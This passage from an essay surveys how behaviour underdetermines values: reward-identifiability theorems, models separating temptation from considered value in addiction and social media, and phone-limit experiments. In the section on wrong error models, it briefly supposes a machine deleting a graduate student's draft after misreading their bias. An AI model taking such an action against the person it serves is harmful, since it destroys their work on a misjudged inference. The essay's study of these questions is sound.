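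Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising explanations that take a long time to run. This doesn't remove the planner that ignores its input, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. To reach the same conclusion about the greedy pair and its negation, they must also assume that a planner can read the code of a reward function. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that treats the gambler as acting on reflex on weekdays and perfectly rationally at weekends.

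### What is proved and what is conjectured

The results about complexity, unlike the first theorem and the regret bound, depend on a measure of simplicity. They hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the steps above are short. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes a million symbols. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

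Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on mostly qualitative arguments, that the sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible decomposition has to specify how far the person falls short in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs imply either no shortfall or the same shortfall at every step.

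Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument, as Savage did about his gambles. A sensible decomposition therefore seems to contain information about the person judging as well as the gambler. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

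These arguments make a good case that the sensible decomposition is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the policy. The gambler's policy is also complicated, since it comes from a brain. If brains contain something close to values and a flawed process for pursuing them, the shortest program for the policy might derive it from the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer, which is plausible but far from proven, is that the policy doesn't appear to determine in any simple way which acts are mistakes, so the sensible decomposition must contain extra information.

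Whether or not the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity cannot reliably identify the sensible pair. If the conjecture is true, that preference favours absurd explanations. If it is false, the sensible pair may be the simplest, but it is simpler than the degenerate pairs and its own negation by at most a small constant, which a change of description language could reverse.

### Ambiguities that more observation can reduce

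Researchers already knew that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option is better. A more serious kind concerns which step in a sequence carries the reward. If the gambler walks to the casino every evening, they may enjoy the walk or merely put up with it. In general, an observer can replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

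r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state, E denotes an average over the possible next states, γ is the weight given to the next step, and h is any function of the state. This adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) establishes that behaviour alone determines the reward function only up to a change of this kind, even if the observer knows how the person plans.

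Observing the person in a different environment can help. If a casino opens next door, people who liked the walk and people who tolerated it may start to behave differently. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments recovers their reward function up to a constant.

But that proof assumes the person is noisily rational in both environments. New environments can't help when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already specifies what the person does in every environment. Suppose the gambler moves to a town with no slot machines and reads every night. The reflex explanation still fits, because the reflex already included reading when there is no slot machine.

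*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity within a model of behaviour from error in the model itself. Every simple model of human behaviour contains errors, so a system might try to learn a better one from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when the system tries to learn both the model and the reward function from the same behaviour.

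Economists often remove the ordinary ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. The researchers set the reward for abandoning a story at zero, infer from behaviour what each further chapter is worth to readers, and use the results to work out which chapters to charge for. This may predict sales well, but if cliffhangers keep some readers going through a story they wish they had never started, the model will still record that they value the next chapter. Rawat and Rust warn that fixing the wrong reward gives wrong estimates even when the model fits perfectly.

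Knowing a person's bias exactly may still not be enough to infer their preferences. Many experiments suggest that people discount the future hyperbolically, for instance by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). People who discount this way can change their minds as a cost gets closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. At the outset the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person who doesn't foresee their change of mind will join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

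Now imagine a second person with the same bias who enjoys owning a gym card, which is worth 1 unit to them, and dislikes exercise, which is worth −1 and brings no benefits. Joining is again worth 1 and exercising −1, so the two people make the same choices with the same probabilities. A friend who gave future rewards their full weight would tell the first person to exercise, for a total of 13 units, and the second not to.

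Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but makes different behaviour optimal for someone who discounts at a constant rate, except at one particular rate. Even unlimited data from that environment would not remove the ambiguity.

Beliefs add a further unknown. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world. If the gambler cares only about money, the evenings spent gambling suggest false beliefs about the odds. If the gambler knows the odds, they suggest a willingness to pay for the experience. Rawat and Rust mention a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves. This was possible because it was safe to assume that the server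 wanted to win, whereas no assumption about what the gambler wants is as safe.

The newest results still depend on assumptions about rationality. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims for a reward function that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour, which is easier than recovering the exact one, but it still relies on players being close to optimal. Rawat and Rust conclude that recovering a unique reward function requires strong prior assumptions, and note that little work exists on people who are only partly rational.

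### How people read one another's motives

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem also applies to people, who seem to infer each other's preferences from behaviour every day. If the gambler sold their car to keep playing, most of their friends would conclude that something had gone wrong. Friends can reach such conclusions, and often agree, because they share normative assumptions about what people tend to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

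Speech is behaviour too, so if the gambler tells a friend that they want to stop, the policy already includes those words, and every decomposition in the table can account for them. On the reflex explanation, for example, the gambler says them by reflex. The words are evidence of a value only if the friend assumes that people who say such things usually mean them. That assumption is very reasonable, but observation cannot establish it without other assumptions of the same kind.

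Successful prediction cannot show that the friend's reading is right either, since all compatible decompositions make the same predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict it. The Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a stance people take to work out what someone wants so they can help that person get it.

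Normative assumptions need not be controversial. One example is that severe pain is usually bad for people. Noisy rationality is another, and it works well where people's mistakes are small or random. Choosing a driving route is such a case, because cravings rarely affect which road a driver takes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to infer which routes Google Maps users prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

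Better assumptions might come from the idea that human biases are a good use of limited brainpower, at least in the environments our ancestors lived in. Armstrong and Mindermann think this idea would be extremely hard to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. They hope instead that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough to infer the rest from data, and they use the example of a poker player to suggest that the details of how people make decisions might help reveal their preferences.

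### Would a person's other values expose a craving?

Friends also know what else the gambler cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine could use such knowledge, because many of our values depend on others. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if you have never seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. Someone who gets a flu jab probably values being vaccinated because they value not having flu. The paper writes the value of an outcome o as

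V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself. Each Impact term is the difference that o makes, according to the person's beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ.

When a craving conflicts with a person's other values, inference from choices alone treats the conflict as evidence that the person values the craved activity more. Suppose reading is worth zero and has no side effects, while an evening at the slot machine loses the gambler money worth 3 units and sleep worth 1. Their choices imply that V(playing) is 2.9, so r(playing), the value of playing for its own sake, has to be 6.9. If the habit did more harm and the choices stayed the same, r(playing) would have to be higher. The same reasoning would assign a very high reward to the current that Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid to reach.

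The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the gambler acts rationally on their values, an assumption de Font-Reaulx makes explicitly. Without that assumption, the structure rules out very little. The equation still holds if every value is zero, or if every value's sign is reversed, since each Impact term then changes sign too. A coherent set of values can therefore have a degenerate or negated explanation, just as a single choice can.

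The structure is more useful for finding mistakes that come from false beliefs. If the gambler plays only to pay the rent and believes a big win is due, playing has no value to them once they learn the odds. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do in such a case, giving the example of someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless.

But many gamblers know the odds. For them, the equation leaves a large value on gambling that nothing else supports and several other values oppose. That is a good reason to suspect a craving. A violinist who has given up sleep, money and a safer career to play might look the same, since a love of music doesn't have to serve any further purpose.

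## Models that separate temptation from value

A model that treats the gambler and the violinist differently does so because someone built the difference in. The simplest way to build it in is to give each option two terms, its considered value R and its temptation T, and let both influence the choice:

P(a) = exp(R(a) + T(a)) / Σ exp(R(a′) + T(a′))

Counting R as what the person wants and T as interference is a normative assumption. Choices reveal only the sum of R and T, so to separate them a modeller has to tie T to something observable that varies while R stays the same. Researchers have tried the delay before a reward, cues in the surroundings, and the item a person has just watched. A well-known rival theory sets T to zero and explains addiction entirely through R.

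### Rewards close at hand

Hyperbolic discounting, which made the gym member in the previous section change their mind about exercising, can also make a nearby treat hard to resist. A reward d steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this pattern into a program that infers preferences. They distinguish *naive* discounters, who expect to weigh things later as they do now, from *sophisticated* ones, who foresee their changes of mind and plan around them.

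In their example, Alice and Beth each walk across a small grid of streets to find lunch. They can choose a vegetarian café or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. One branch is slightly closer to the starting point, and the other is on the shortest route to the café. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another, possibly negative, one step later, so a doughnut can be enjoyable at first and regrettable afterwards.

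An example with invented numbers shows why the two walkers take different routes. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 9 at both times. The nearer doughnut branch is three steps away and the other is four. The café is six steps away, or eight by a detour that avoids the doughnuts. With k = 1, the café by the short route is worth 9/7 + 9/8 = 2.4 at the start, and the nearer doughnuts are worth 10/4 − 4/5 = 1.7. Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the second branch, the doughnuts are worth 10 − 4/2 = 8 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 9/3 + 9/4 = 5.25, so she goes in for a doughnut. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in doughnuts. At the start, the detour is worth 9/9 + 9/10 = 1.9 to her, which is still more than the nearer doughnuts, so she takes it.

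To work backwards from a walk to a preference, Evans and colleagues define a large set of possible walkers. Each has particular utilities, beliefs about which places are open, a level of random error, and a type and strength of discounting. Bayes' rule then gives

P(walker | walk) ∝ P(walk | walker) · P(walker)

A consistent doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch, so Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, then with the numbers above, each of the café's two payoffs must be more than about 6.3, or she would never have set off for it, and less than about 13.7, or she would have walked past the doughnuts.

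The same method can infer that the walker prefers the option chosen less often. In one set of three outings, the walker eats doughnuts twice and takes the long detour to the café once. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and a higher probability if very erratic walkers are assumed from the start to be rare.

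Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgement of 50 people, 54 per cent of whom also thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen the walker go to the café on earlier outings rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a new walk. But when 71 others wrote their own explanations without that background, they more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop had closed. People seem to look for temptation mainly when they already have some independent idea of what the person wants.

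The model's normative assumption is that the walker values the undiscounted total. If impatience is part of a person's values, Alice got what she wanted at every moment. Even someone who accepts the assumption and knows the exact discounting formula may be unable to recover the rewards, as Skalse and Abate's gym example showed. The model also ties temptation to delay alone. A smoker who carries a packet all day can reach a cigarette equally fast at any hour, but may crave one only after coffee.

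### Cues that take over a choice

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) start from three premises: addicts often use a drug by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger those mistakes, and addicts understand this susceptibility and try to manage it. In their model, a cue can switch an addict from a "cold" mode to a "hot" mode, in which they use the drug whatever they would otherwise prefer.

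The same behaviour can imply opposite preferences, depending on whether a model allows cues to override choice. In a simplified example, a smoker smoked on 90 days out of 100. If every day was a free choice, a noisily rational model puts the value of smoking ln(90/10) = 2.2 units above that of not smoking. But if cues took over on 88 of the days when the smoker smoked, only 12 days were free choices, and the smoker smoked on 2 of them. The model then puts smoking ln(10/2) = 1.6 units below not smoking.

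An observer who can see the cues can choose between the two explanations. On a holiday far from the usual cues, the smoker should light up on nine days in ten if the first explanation is right, and on about one day in six if the second is. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005), a plainer account of the theory, describes something close to this experiment. American veterans who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often at home than other young male addicts of the period. Bernheim and Rangel think it plausible that the veterans met fewer familiar triggers at home, although home presumably also differed from Vietnam in price, danger and company.

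They also point to how rarely smokers manage to quit. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Withdrawal is worst at the beginning, so many people relapse after the worst has passed. Fading withdrawal can't easily explain these late relapses, but cues could, because they can appear at any time.

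The model's normative assumption is that cold choices express what a person wants and hot ones don't. Bernheim and Rangel justify this without claiming that all impulses are mistakes. In their account, a fast, simple brain mechanism learns which actions bring quick rewards and usually guides people well. They call some drug use a mistake because addictive substances act on that mechanism directly, as well as through the experience of taking them.

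This justification is harder to apply to a slot machine or a video feed, because neither puts a substance into the bloodstream. Bernheim and Rangel note continuing debate over whether television and internet use can be clinically addictive. Some responses to cues are also consistent with a person's values. The smell of coffee, for example, makes many people want a cup that they are happy to drink. Bernheim and Rangel published a broader framework in 2009 for deciding which choices to disregard, but in the addiction model the modeller has to decide this before inference begins.

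### One more video

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a person using a feed of videos or posts. They introduce the model with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host has to decide whether to refill it without knowing whether the guest loves crisps or hopes that someone will take the bowl away. In the model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

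In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has an impulsive part, "system 1", and a reflective part, "system 2". After each item, system 1 has a probability p of moving the user on to the next one before system 2 can react. They call p the *moreishness* of the content. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would be worth 1 unit to the user if spent on something else.

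A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives the user a net v − 1. After that the user would like to leave but can only do so when system 1 lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of 1. Adding the phases together gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected net value is negative, it leaves the app closed, and both quantities are zero. The table applies these formulas to five invented cases.

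| v | q | p | Expected items per session | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 49 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 (29 if the user stayed) | 0 (−9 if the user stayed) |

The first two users get very different value from sessions of the same average length. The whole distribution of lengths is also the same. When p and q differ, the probability of a session of exactly t items is

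(1 − p)(1 − q)(pᵗ − qᵗ)/(p − q)

and swapping p with q leaves this unchanged. For both users 5 per cent of sessions end after a single item, and every other length is equally common for the two of them. A platform could record a million sessions from each and still not know which user was glad of the time.

Other evidence, such as asking how many items they had wanted to watch, would quickly distinguish the two users. The first would answer 10 on average and the second 2. Long sessions differ most in their value to the two users. By a formula in the same paper, a session that reaches 30 items is worth about 142 to the first user and −17 to the second. Design changes, such as suggesting a break, could also help. A break makes little difference to people who still want more, but gives system 2 a chance to end the session if only impulse is keeping them there. Later researchers have fitted a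 related model, which divides an item's appeal into enrichment and temptation, to users' ratings.

In the last three cases, a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. Use grows from 11 items a session to 19 while the user's net value falls from 9 to 1, and then the user quits. Use peaks at 20 items, when p is 10/11 and the net value is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement gives the user zero net value.

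In a mixed population, the platform would get some warning. A user whose time is worth 1.2 per item instead of 1 would stay when p is 0.5 but leave before it reached 0.9. As p rose, the number of visitors would therefore fall while the remaining users' sessions got longer.

Moreish content can be good for people, because what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose v is 2 + p, with q still at 0.9. Raising p from 0 to about 0.68 then increases the net value from 10 to nearly 15. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.95, where sessions average nearly 30 items and the net value is again zero. Engagement can also mislead when there is no temptation at all. With p at 0, a clear instructional series of two items worth 6 each gives a net value of 10, while a rambling series of ten items worth 1.5 each gives only 5.

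Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that their model counts system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Session lengths can't justify that choice, and someone who thought system 1's enjoyment also mattered would calculate different values from the same sessions. The model also assumes that each item's appeal is independent of the others and that users know roughly what a visit will be worth. It leaves out habit, so yesterday's viewing has no effect on today's appetite, which makes it a poor model of addiction.

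### Addiction without a mistake

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made habit the centre of their theory. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually come from people with stable preferences who look ahead and do what is best for themselves. A person's enjoyment of a good at any moment depends on how much they consume now, c, and on a stock S built up by past consumption, which changes at the rate

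dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past use wear off. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers future well-being and earnings. A rational smoker adds these losses to the price of a packet and smokes only if the cigarette is worth the total.

In their definition, a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

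(σ + 2δ)·A > B

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, A is how much past use adds to the appeal of present use, and B is how quickly the harm from a larger stock accelerates. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. The definition covers music, jogging, work and religion as well as cocaine. A violinist may be as addicted as a smoker, but past practice makes the violinist better off later, while past smoking makes the smoker worse off.

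Strong addictions in this theory have tipping points. If half the stock S wears off each period and the best plan is to consume 0.7S − 2, a person with a stock of 10 consumes 5, which replaces what wears off. Someone who starts at 11 consumes slightly more than wears off, and after ten periods is consuming 9.3. Someone with identical tastes who starts at 9 is down to 0.7 by then and soon stops altogether. An observer who inferred their preferences from consumption alone would conclude that they wanted very different things, when only their histories differed. Tipping points also explain why people give up strong addictions abruptly and why few people smoke just a little.

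There is evidence that addicts do look ahead. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, tested the theory on cigarette demand and found that more addicted smokers respond more to price in the long run than less addicted ones. Younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. Becker and Murphy can accommodate this short-sightedness because their definition of rationality allows any degree of impatience, including ignoring the future entirely. They therefore treat it as a preference, whereas Evans and colleagues would treat it as a bias.

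These results don't rule out mistakes in addiction. Bernheim and Rangel accept that drug users cut back when they expect prices to rise, because people in the cold mode also plan. Abrupt quitting doesn't rule out mistakes either, because the model of video feeds predicts it for a user with a serious conflict between impulse and reflection.

Expressions of regret are harder for Becker and Murphy to explain, though they have a partial answer. A smoker can wish they had never started and still be right that smoking is the best course now, given their accumulated stock of past smoking. That covers much of what smokers say about their past. It doesn't explain why some addicts who expect cravings commit themselves to locked clinics so that they can't act on them, because in the standard theory of choice, losing an option can never make a person better off.

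Becker and Murphy's theory and the cue-triggered model could predict next week's smoking equally well but lead a machine to act differently. A machine that adopted Becker and Murphy's theory would keep the smoker supplied and perhaps look for a cheaper shop, while one that adopted the cue-triggered model might move the ashtray out of sight.

### When the model of error is wrong

Adding the wrong bias to a model is risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

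The size of a bias matters as well as its type. In the first section's example, a phone in the hand added 3 units of pull to the videos, which put them 2 units ahead of a violin that was really worth 1 unit more. An observer who knows about the phone but guesses the size of the pull will estimate the violin's advantage as

estimated advantage = assumed pull − 2

With the correct pull of 3, this gives the right answer of 1. An observer who assumes a pull of 2.5 gets 0.5, which is too low but still favours the violin. An observer who assumes 1.5 puts videos ahead by 0.5, much less than the 2 units they would infer by ignoring the phone.

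More data makes an observer with the wrong model more confident but no more accurate. Suppose an observer who assumes noisy rationality starts out thinking it equally likely that the violin is worth 1 unit more than videos, which is true, and that videos are worth 2 units more than the violin. After ten evenings, nine of them spent on videos, the observer's odds have gone from even to about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

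Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They say they would have liked to study real people, but they couldn't choose their subjects' biases and had no ground truth about their subjects' values to check the answers against. Asking people for their true reward functions would require a theory of which biases affected the replies, and an error in that theory would go unnoticed. With simulated people, the researchers could set the rewards themselves and see how well an observer recovered them.

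"Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference" alters the standard equation for optimal planning in eight ways to represent biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. It tests the resulting planners in small artificial environments and a driving simulator. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the inferred rewards could be worse than no inference. In one example, a short-sighted agent collects a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. An observer who assumes that the agent saw both concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

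An observer who assumed the correct type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as assuming steep discounting when the agent was planning only a few steps ahead.

Biased behaviour could also be more informative than perfect behaviour if the observer modelled it correctly. In the driving simulator, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared about speed enough. Watching the short-sighted driver gave Chan and colleagues about half the information they needed to identify the driver's preferences, while the far-sighted one gave almost none. Alice's lapse was informative for a similar reason, because it put an upper limit on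 how much more the café was worth to her than the doughnuts. If a perfectly consistent walker went to the café, the observer would learn only that it was worth more.

Temptation could therefore help an observer who understood it. But Chan and colleagues note that in practice this requires a precise model of the person's biases. Their simulated people each had only one bias, which the researchers had chosen.

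### Learning the errors from data

Guessing a person's bias can be dangerous, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an observer can't learn it from the data without making some assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for the weakest assumptions that might work. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, then separately tried adding two others: that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

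The demonstrators were simulated walkers on grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each grid. Some walkers were rational, and others were naive or sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type was simulated with and without random noise. A neural network learned how the walkers turned rewards into moves. The researchers then inferred the rewards and measured how much of the maximum possible reward a machine would earn by acting on the inferred ones.

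Learning the planner helped on average. An observer that assumed perfect rationality earned 67 per cent of the maximum reward, and one that assumed noisy rationality earned 80 per cent. An observer that learned the planner earned about 90 per cent when it knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 training examples, and 86 per cent when it knew none but started from a nearly optimal planner.

The results were less consistent for noisy naive discounters, the walkers most like a person giving in to temptation. With known rewards, the learned planner obtained 98.5 per cent, compared with 77 per cent from assuming noisy rationality. Without known rewards, it obtained 76 per cent, so learning the bias brought no benefit.

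When Shah and colleagues removed the nearly optimal starting point, the average fell to about 3 per cent. Yet that version still predicted behaviour better. For rational walkers, it predicted 72 per cent of moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the starting point. A developer choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted.

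The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For a rational walker, an exact planning algorithm earned 98 per cent of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87 per cent, a loss larger than most of the gains from learning the bias. Better networks could reduce that loss, but the method's assumptions would remain. If the gambler is far from optimal, starting from a nearly optimal planner pushes the model towards inferring that the gambler loves gambling. Known rewards from other parts of the gambler's life would help only if the gambler made the same kinds of mistakes there, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

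More recent work suggests that variation in the available options could help. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, studies an AI that chooses for a person, sometimes following the person's preferences and sometimes its own. Each set of preferences follows a *Luce rule*, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to that option's fixed weight, as in noisy rationality. Suleymanov shows that, except in special cases, an observer can use the AI's choices alone to work out how similar the two sets of preferences are.

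The mathematics would look much the same for one person with two rules, one for value and one for temptation. Suppose each rule governs half of someone's evenings. The value rule gives the violin a weight of 8 and videos a weight of 1, and the temptation rule reverses them, so each activity takes up 50 per cent of evenings. If a good novel becomes available, with a weight of 8 under the value rule and 1 under the temptation rule, the violin falls to 29 per cent but videos fall only to 43 per cent. Under a single Luce rule, the violin and videos would have stayed equal however appealing the novel was.

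The uneven drop is therefore evidence of two rules. But the same drop would appear if the person felt energetic on half their evenings and tired on the rest, and was glad of the videos when tired. Deciding whether one of the rules is temptation requires evidence about how the person regards the evenings when they follow it.

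## Behavioural tests that can tell craving from value

People's behaviour sometimes shows how they regard their own later choices. Someone who asks a friend at noon to change the password to their gambling account is acting on a view about what they will do at nine that evening. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a test that uses this request still needs an assumption about what the request means. But such assumptions are narrower than "people prefer what they choose", and we can usually think of a case in which they would be false.

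Checking for symptoms of addiction doesn't distinguish craving from value well. Psychologists often list six signs: a person is preoccupied with the activity, needs more and more of it to be satisfied, uses it to change their mood, feels bad without it, returns to it after trying to stop, and lets it crowd out other things. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked nearly 2,000 American adults 16 questions about such signs in their phone use. About 84 per cent often or always had at least one of the milder signs, and 41 per cent had at least one of the more severe ones.

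A serious violinist would give worrying answers to the same questions. Practice has grown from one hour a night to three. The violinist plays to calm down, gets irritable on holidays without the instrument, has twice tried to cut back and sees less of old friends. These signs measure how strongly someone is attached to an activity, and love can produce as strong an attachment as craving. It is more informative to see how the attachment changes with factors such as the timing of the choice or the surroundings.

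### Choosing ahead of time

One test compares what people choose for next week with what they choose when the time comes. The test depends on temptation acting mostly on options close at hand, as it does in models of hyperbolic discounting and cue-triggered choice. If it does, an advance choice is closer to considered value. In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, people judge an activity in advance by its ordinary utility, but in the moment they choose as if each hour were worth γ more. This γ corresponds to T in the previous section and can be inferred from the gap between the two choices.

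People can do more or less of something than they planned. The viewer plans to watch videos for half an hour and watches for three hours. The violinist is more likely to plan three hours of practice and do two, because scales are dull and resting is easier. Phone use seems to be more like watching videos, since only 0.5 per cent of the people in the survey thought they used their phones too little.

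In *Digital addiction*, a later review for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) apply the same idea to app features. A better search tool and autoplay might each add ten minutes a day, and so look the same in usage logs. But if people who get the search tool then allow themselves more time on the app the next week, while people who get autoplay allow themselves less, the search tool is merely engaging and autoplay is addictive. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Courts may need some such distinction. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

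A change of plan isn't always a lapse, since someone who intended to practise may instead spend the evening talking to a friend who has had bad news. Advance choices can also be distorted. On Sunday, it takes no effort to pick an educational documentary for Thursday, and a violinist who fears a parent will schedule plenty of practice.

People may also be wrong about what they enjoy. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who learns her own tastes from experiences that a company selects. Suppose she thinks an app's clips are worth 3 to her each evening and messages from friends 1, but the true values are 1 and 3. If she always gets both together, she expects 4 and receives 4, so she never discovers her mistake. Even when choosing calmly in advance, she would wrongly pick the clips. In the model, people learn best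 by trying things one at a time, but a company that profits from the mistake has a reason to keep the bundle.

### Paying for a limit

A person who pays for a commitment device seems to expect that they will later make a choice they don't want to make now. The best evidence of this kind about phones is the experiment in *Digital Addiction*.

Allcott and colleagues ran their study from spring to summer 2020, recruiting people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that gave no hint of the topic. Participants installed an app that logged their screen time, and the results cover 1,933 of those who completed the study. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

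A random 60 per cent of participants got a tool for setting a daily limit on each app, and any change took effect the next day. Some could extend a limit as soon as they reached it, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, although about two in five would give up nothing.

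The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. These people cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. If demand is a straight line, a full hour's reduction would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. So if they removed all of the temptation and nothing else,

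γ = 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 an hour

This figure measures temptation in money. A tax of $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the level participants would have chosen for themselves in advance.

Habit makes the effect on use larger. In the fitted model, an extra minute a day over three weeks directly adds about 0.34 of a minute in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and about 0.49 in total. Those added minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so removing temptation for good would reduce use by

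24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

or 31 per cent. That is the source of Allcott and colleagues' estimate that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use.

The estimate assumes that the choice people made in advance was the right one. It also relies on a model that doesn't fit the data perfectly. The model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits weaken, but the effect shrank slightly over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the tool. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger estimates. The participants were people willing to install a tracking app at the start of a pandemic. The surveys led them through setting limits step by step, which probably increased the effect.

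An average of a third also hides large differences between people. In the 2026 review by Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A system that marked down everyone's use by 31 per cent would misjudge both groups. Temptation can also account for a third of use without removing a third of its value. In the model, the loss from temptation is about 22 cents per person per day, because people had no strong wish to spend much of the lost time on anything else.

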